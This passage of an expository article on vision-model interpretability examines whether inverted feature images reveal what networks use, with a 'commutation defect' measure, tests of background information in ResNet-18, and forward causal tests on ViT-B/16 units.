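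Judging reconstructions by eye can miss differences. In another experiment, the researchers fitted a matrix that dims the blue channel, with a coefficient of 0.9. After twelve applications, the reconstructions looked nearly identical to images with no blue, although about 28% of the blue should remain if each application leaves 90%.

The results on colourisation are harder to interpret. The researchers fitted a matrix that turns the features of greyscale photographs into those of the colour versions. It produced plausible colours for skin, trees, grass and sky in new greyscale photographs. They took this as support for the view that the encoder's feature space reflects knowledge of the colours of real objects. But the matrix may only remove the information that the image is grey, leaving the reconstructor to fill in typical colours, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverters did for descriptors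 that contained no colour information.

Even an exact match between edited and real features wouldn't show that SigLIP2 uses colour. A researcher could test whether it does by applying Q to the features of a red car and passing the edited features to the part of the model that compares images with captions. If the output depends on the car's colour, the similarity to the caption "a blue car" should increase.

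### The commutation defect

Shu, who also developed source-grounded inversion, now uses inverted images only as a source of hypotheses, and bases conclusions on the network's derivatives and on interventions with new images. One reason is a counterexample in which a feature records only the length of an image, treated as a list of pixel values. For the two-pixel image (3,1), the length is √10, or about 3.16, and many other images have the same length. But the gradient of this feature at (3,1) is about (0.95, 0.32), which is the original image at lower brightness. A method that sends the feature back through the encoder's derivatives therefore reproduces the original image except for its brightness, even though the feature's value doesn't determine which image produced it.

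Shu also tested whether an inverted image can show how the output depends on the pixels. Backpropagation from the output to the pixels answers this directly. The alternative is to backpropagate only as far as a layer and let an inverter turn the resulting pattern into a picture. The *commutation defect* measures how far the two pictures disagree. (Both methods also weight the slopes by covariances, which puts them on the same scale as pixels and activations.)

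The pictures match for the encoder that adds two pixels. Suppose the output is twice the sum, and the pixels vary independently with a variance of 1. Direct backpropagation gives the slopes (2,2). The alternative multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the sum, which is 2, by the variance of the sum, which is also 2. The inverter receives 4, and the best linear inverter turns this into (2,2). Shu proves that the results always match if the encoder is linear and the inverter uses exact statistics.

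In a nonlinear network, the recovered content can differ completely from what the network uses. Suppose an encoder outputs the size of the difference between two pixels, which vary independently and symmetrically around the same average. This code has no linear correlation with either pixel, so a fixed linear inverter returns a blank picture. But the code's slopes with respect to the pixels aren't zero, because making the brighter pixel brighter increases the code.

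Shu measures the defect by dividing the norm of the difference between the two pictures by the norm of the direct picture. A score of 0 means the pictures are identical, and a blank picture from the inverter would score 1. The average score for a ResNet-18 on 444 photographs of cats and dogs was 1.0001.

Shu then checked how well each picture ranked eight pixel edits by their effect on the output. The direct picture had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the correct order, while the inverted one had 0.01, so it gave practically no information about which edits would raise or lower the output. Shu doesn't separate the effect of the network's nonlinearity from that of the inverter's approximations, and other inverters might do better.

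In another test, on 1,020 bird photographs, channels that Shu selected with the help of inversion still affected the output slightly more than random channels of similar strength. The difference was 0.0020, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.0037.

### Background that reaches the classifier

Shu's earlier inversions of single channels had shown much of the scenery behind the animals. To test whether the channels encode this scenery, Shu blended a faint texture into the backgrounds of 1,024 bird photographs, leaving the birds untouched, and recorded how the features of another ResNet-18 changed.

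Shu divided the channels of one layer into four blocks and compared each block's response with the remaining channels' response. The cosine similarity was 0.56 to 0.60 higher when both responses came from the same photograph than when they came from different photographs with the same texture. Information about the background is therefore spread across the channels, although the test used only 16 directions, which covered 42% of the response.

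The next experiment tested how the classifier combines this information. Shu returned to the ResNet-18 for cats and dogs, and split its last 512 channels by whether their weight for the predicted class was positive or negative. If P and N are the two groups' contributions to the change in that class's score, the measure is

R = (P + N)² / (P² + N²).

Contributions of 3 and −2 partly cancel and give 0.08, while 3 and 2 reinforce each other and give 1.9. Across the 444 photographs, R averaged 0.91 for edits to the background and 1.09 for edits to the animal.

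The cancellation is slight. An R of 0.91 makes the net effect only about 5% smaller than an R of 1 would, and 178 photographs showed no cancellation. The cancellation also depends on the grouping, since R computed over all 512 individual channels averaged 9.3, which indicates strong reinforcement. Unlike the classifier in Shu's two-unit example, this one doesn't ignore the background.

### From an inverted image to a causal claim

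An inverted image can suggest which content to test. A *forward test* then measures whether the output depends on it:

1. Choose the suspected content, such as the grass behind a bird, and an output that it might affect, such as the score for one class.
2. Change that content in the photograph, or change the features that seem to carry it. Prepare a control edit of the same size that leaves the content alone.
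3. Predict the direction of the change in the output, and its size if possible.
4. Run both edits on images that played no part in choosing the content, the features or the prediction.

Changing the photograph, as in the recolouring test proposed for DETR and ViT, tests whether the output depends on the grass at all. Changing a layer's features tests whether that dependence passes through the layer, but the edited features may not correspond to any real photograph. Copying features from another photograph, as Huang and Chang did, reduces this problem, though the combination may still be unnatural.

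Shu predicted that weakening some units in ViT-B/16 would increase a background edit's effect on the output, because those units oppose that effect. Shu selected two groups of 384 units from the 3,072 in one layer. Group A appeared to oppose the edit's effect on the difference between the scores for "American coot" and "brambling". Group B appeared to do the same for the difference between "black swan" and "ruffed grouse". Shu then reduced each group's response to the edit by 10% on 264 photographs that were not used to select the units. The table gives the average change in the size of the edit's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit.

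| Units weakened | Coot against brambling | Swan against grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.3 | −10.9 |
| Group B | −7.6 | +40.5 |

Both predictions held on average. Each group also had the opposite effect on the other pair of classes, although Shu read both differences from the same run of the network. So whether units promote or oppose the background's influence depends on the output, and an inverted image of their features can't show this.

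The effects are very small, partly because Shu weakened the units by only 10%. Even the largest would change the odds between two classes by only about 0.04%. The pattern also doesn't hold for every photograph, since Group A had both of its average effects in only 97 of the 264. The experiment provides evidence about how the network combines its features, but it doesn't show that these units often decide the predicted class.

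An edit that has no effect also supports only a narrow conclusion. Removing the grass may leave the score for "coot" unchanged but alter the score for "grouse", or other features may compensate for the ones the researcher changed. Testing several outputs and larger groups of features can rule out some of these explanations.
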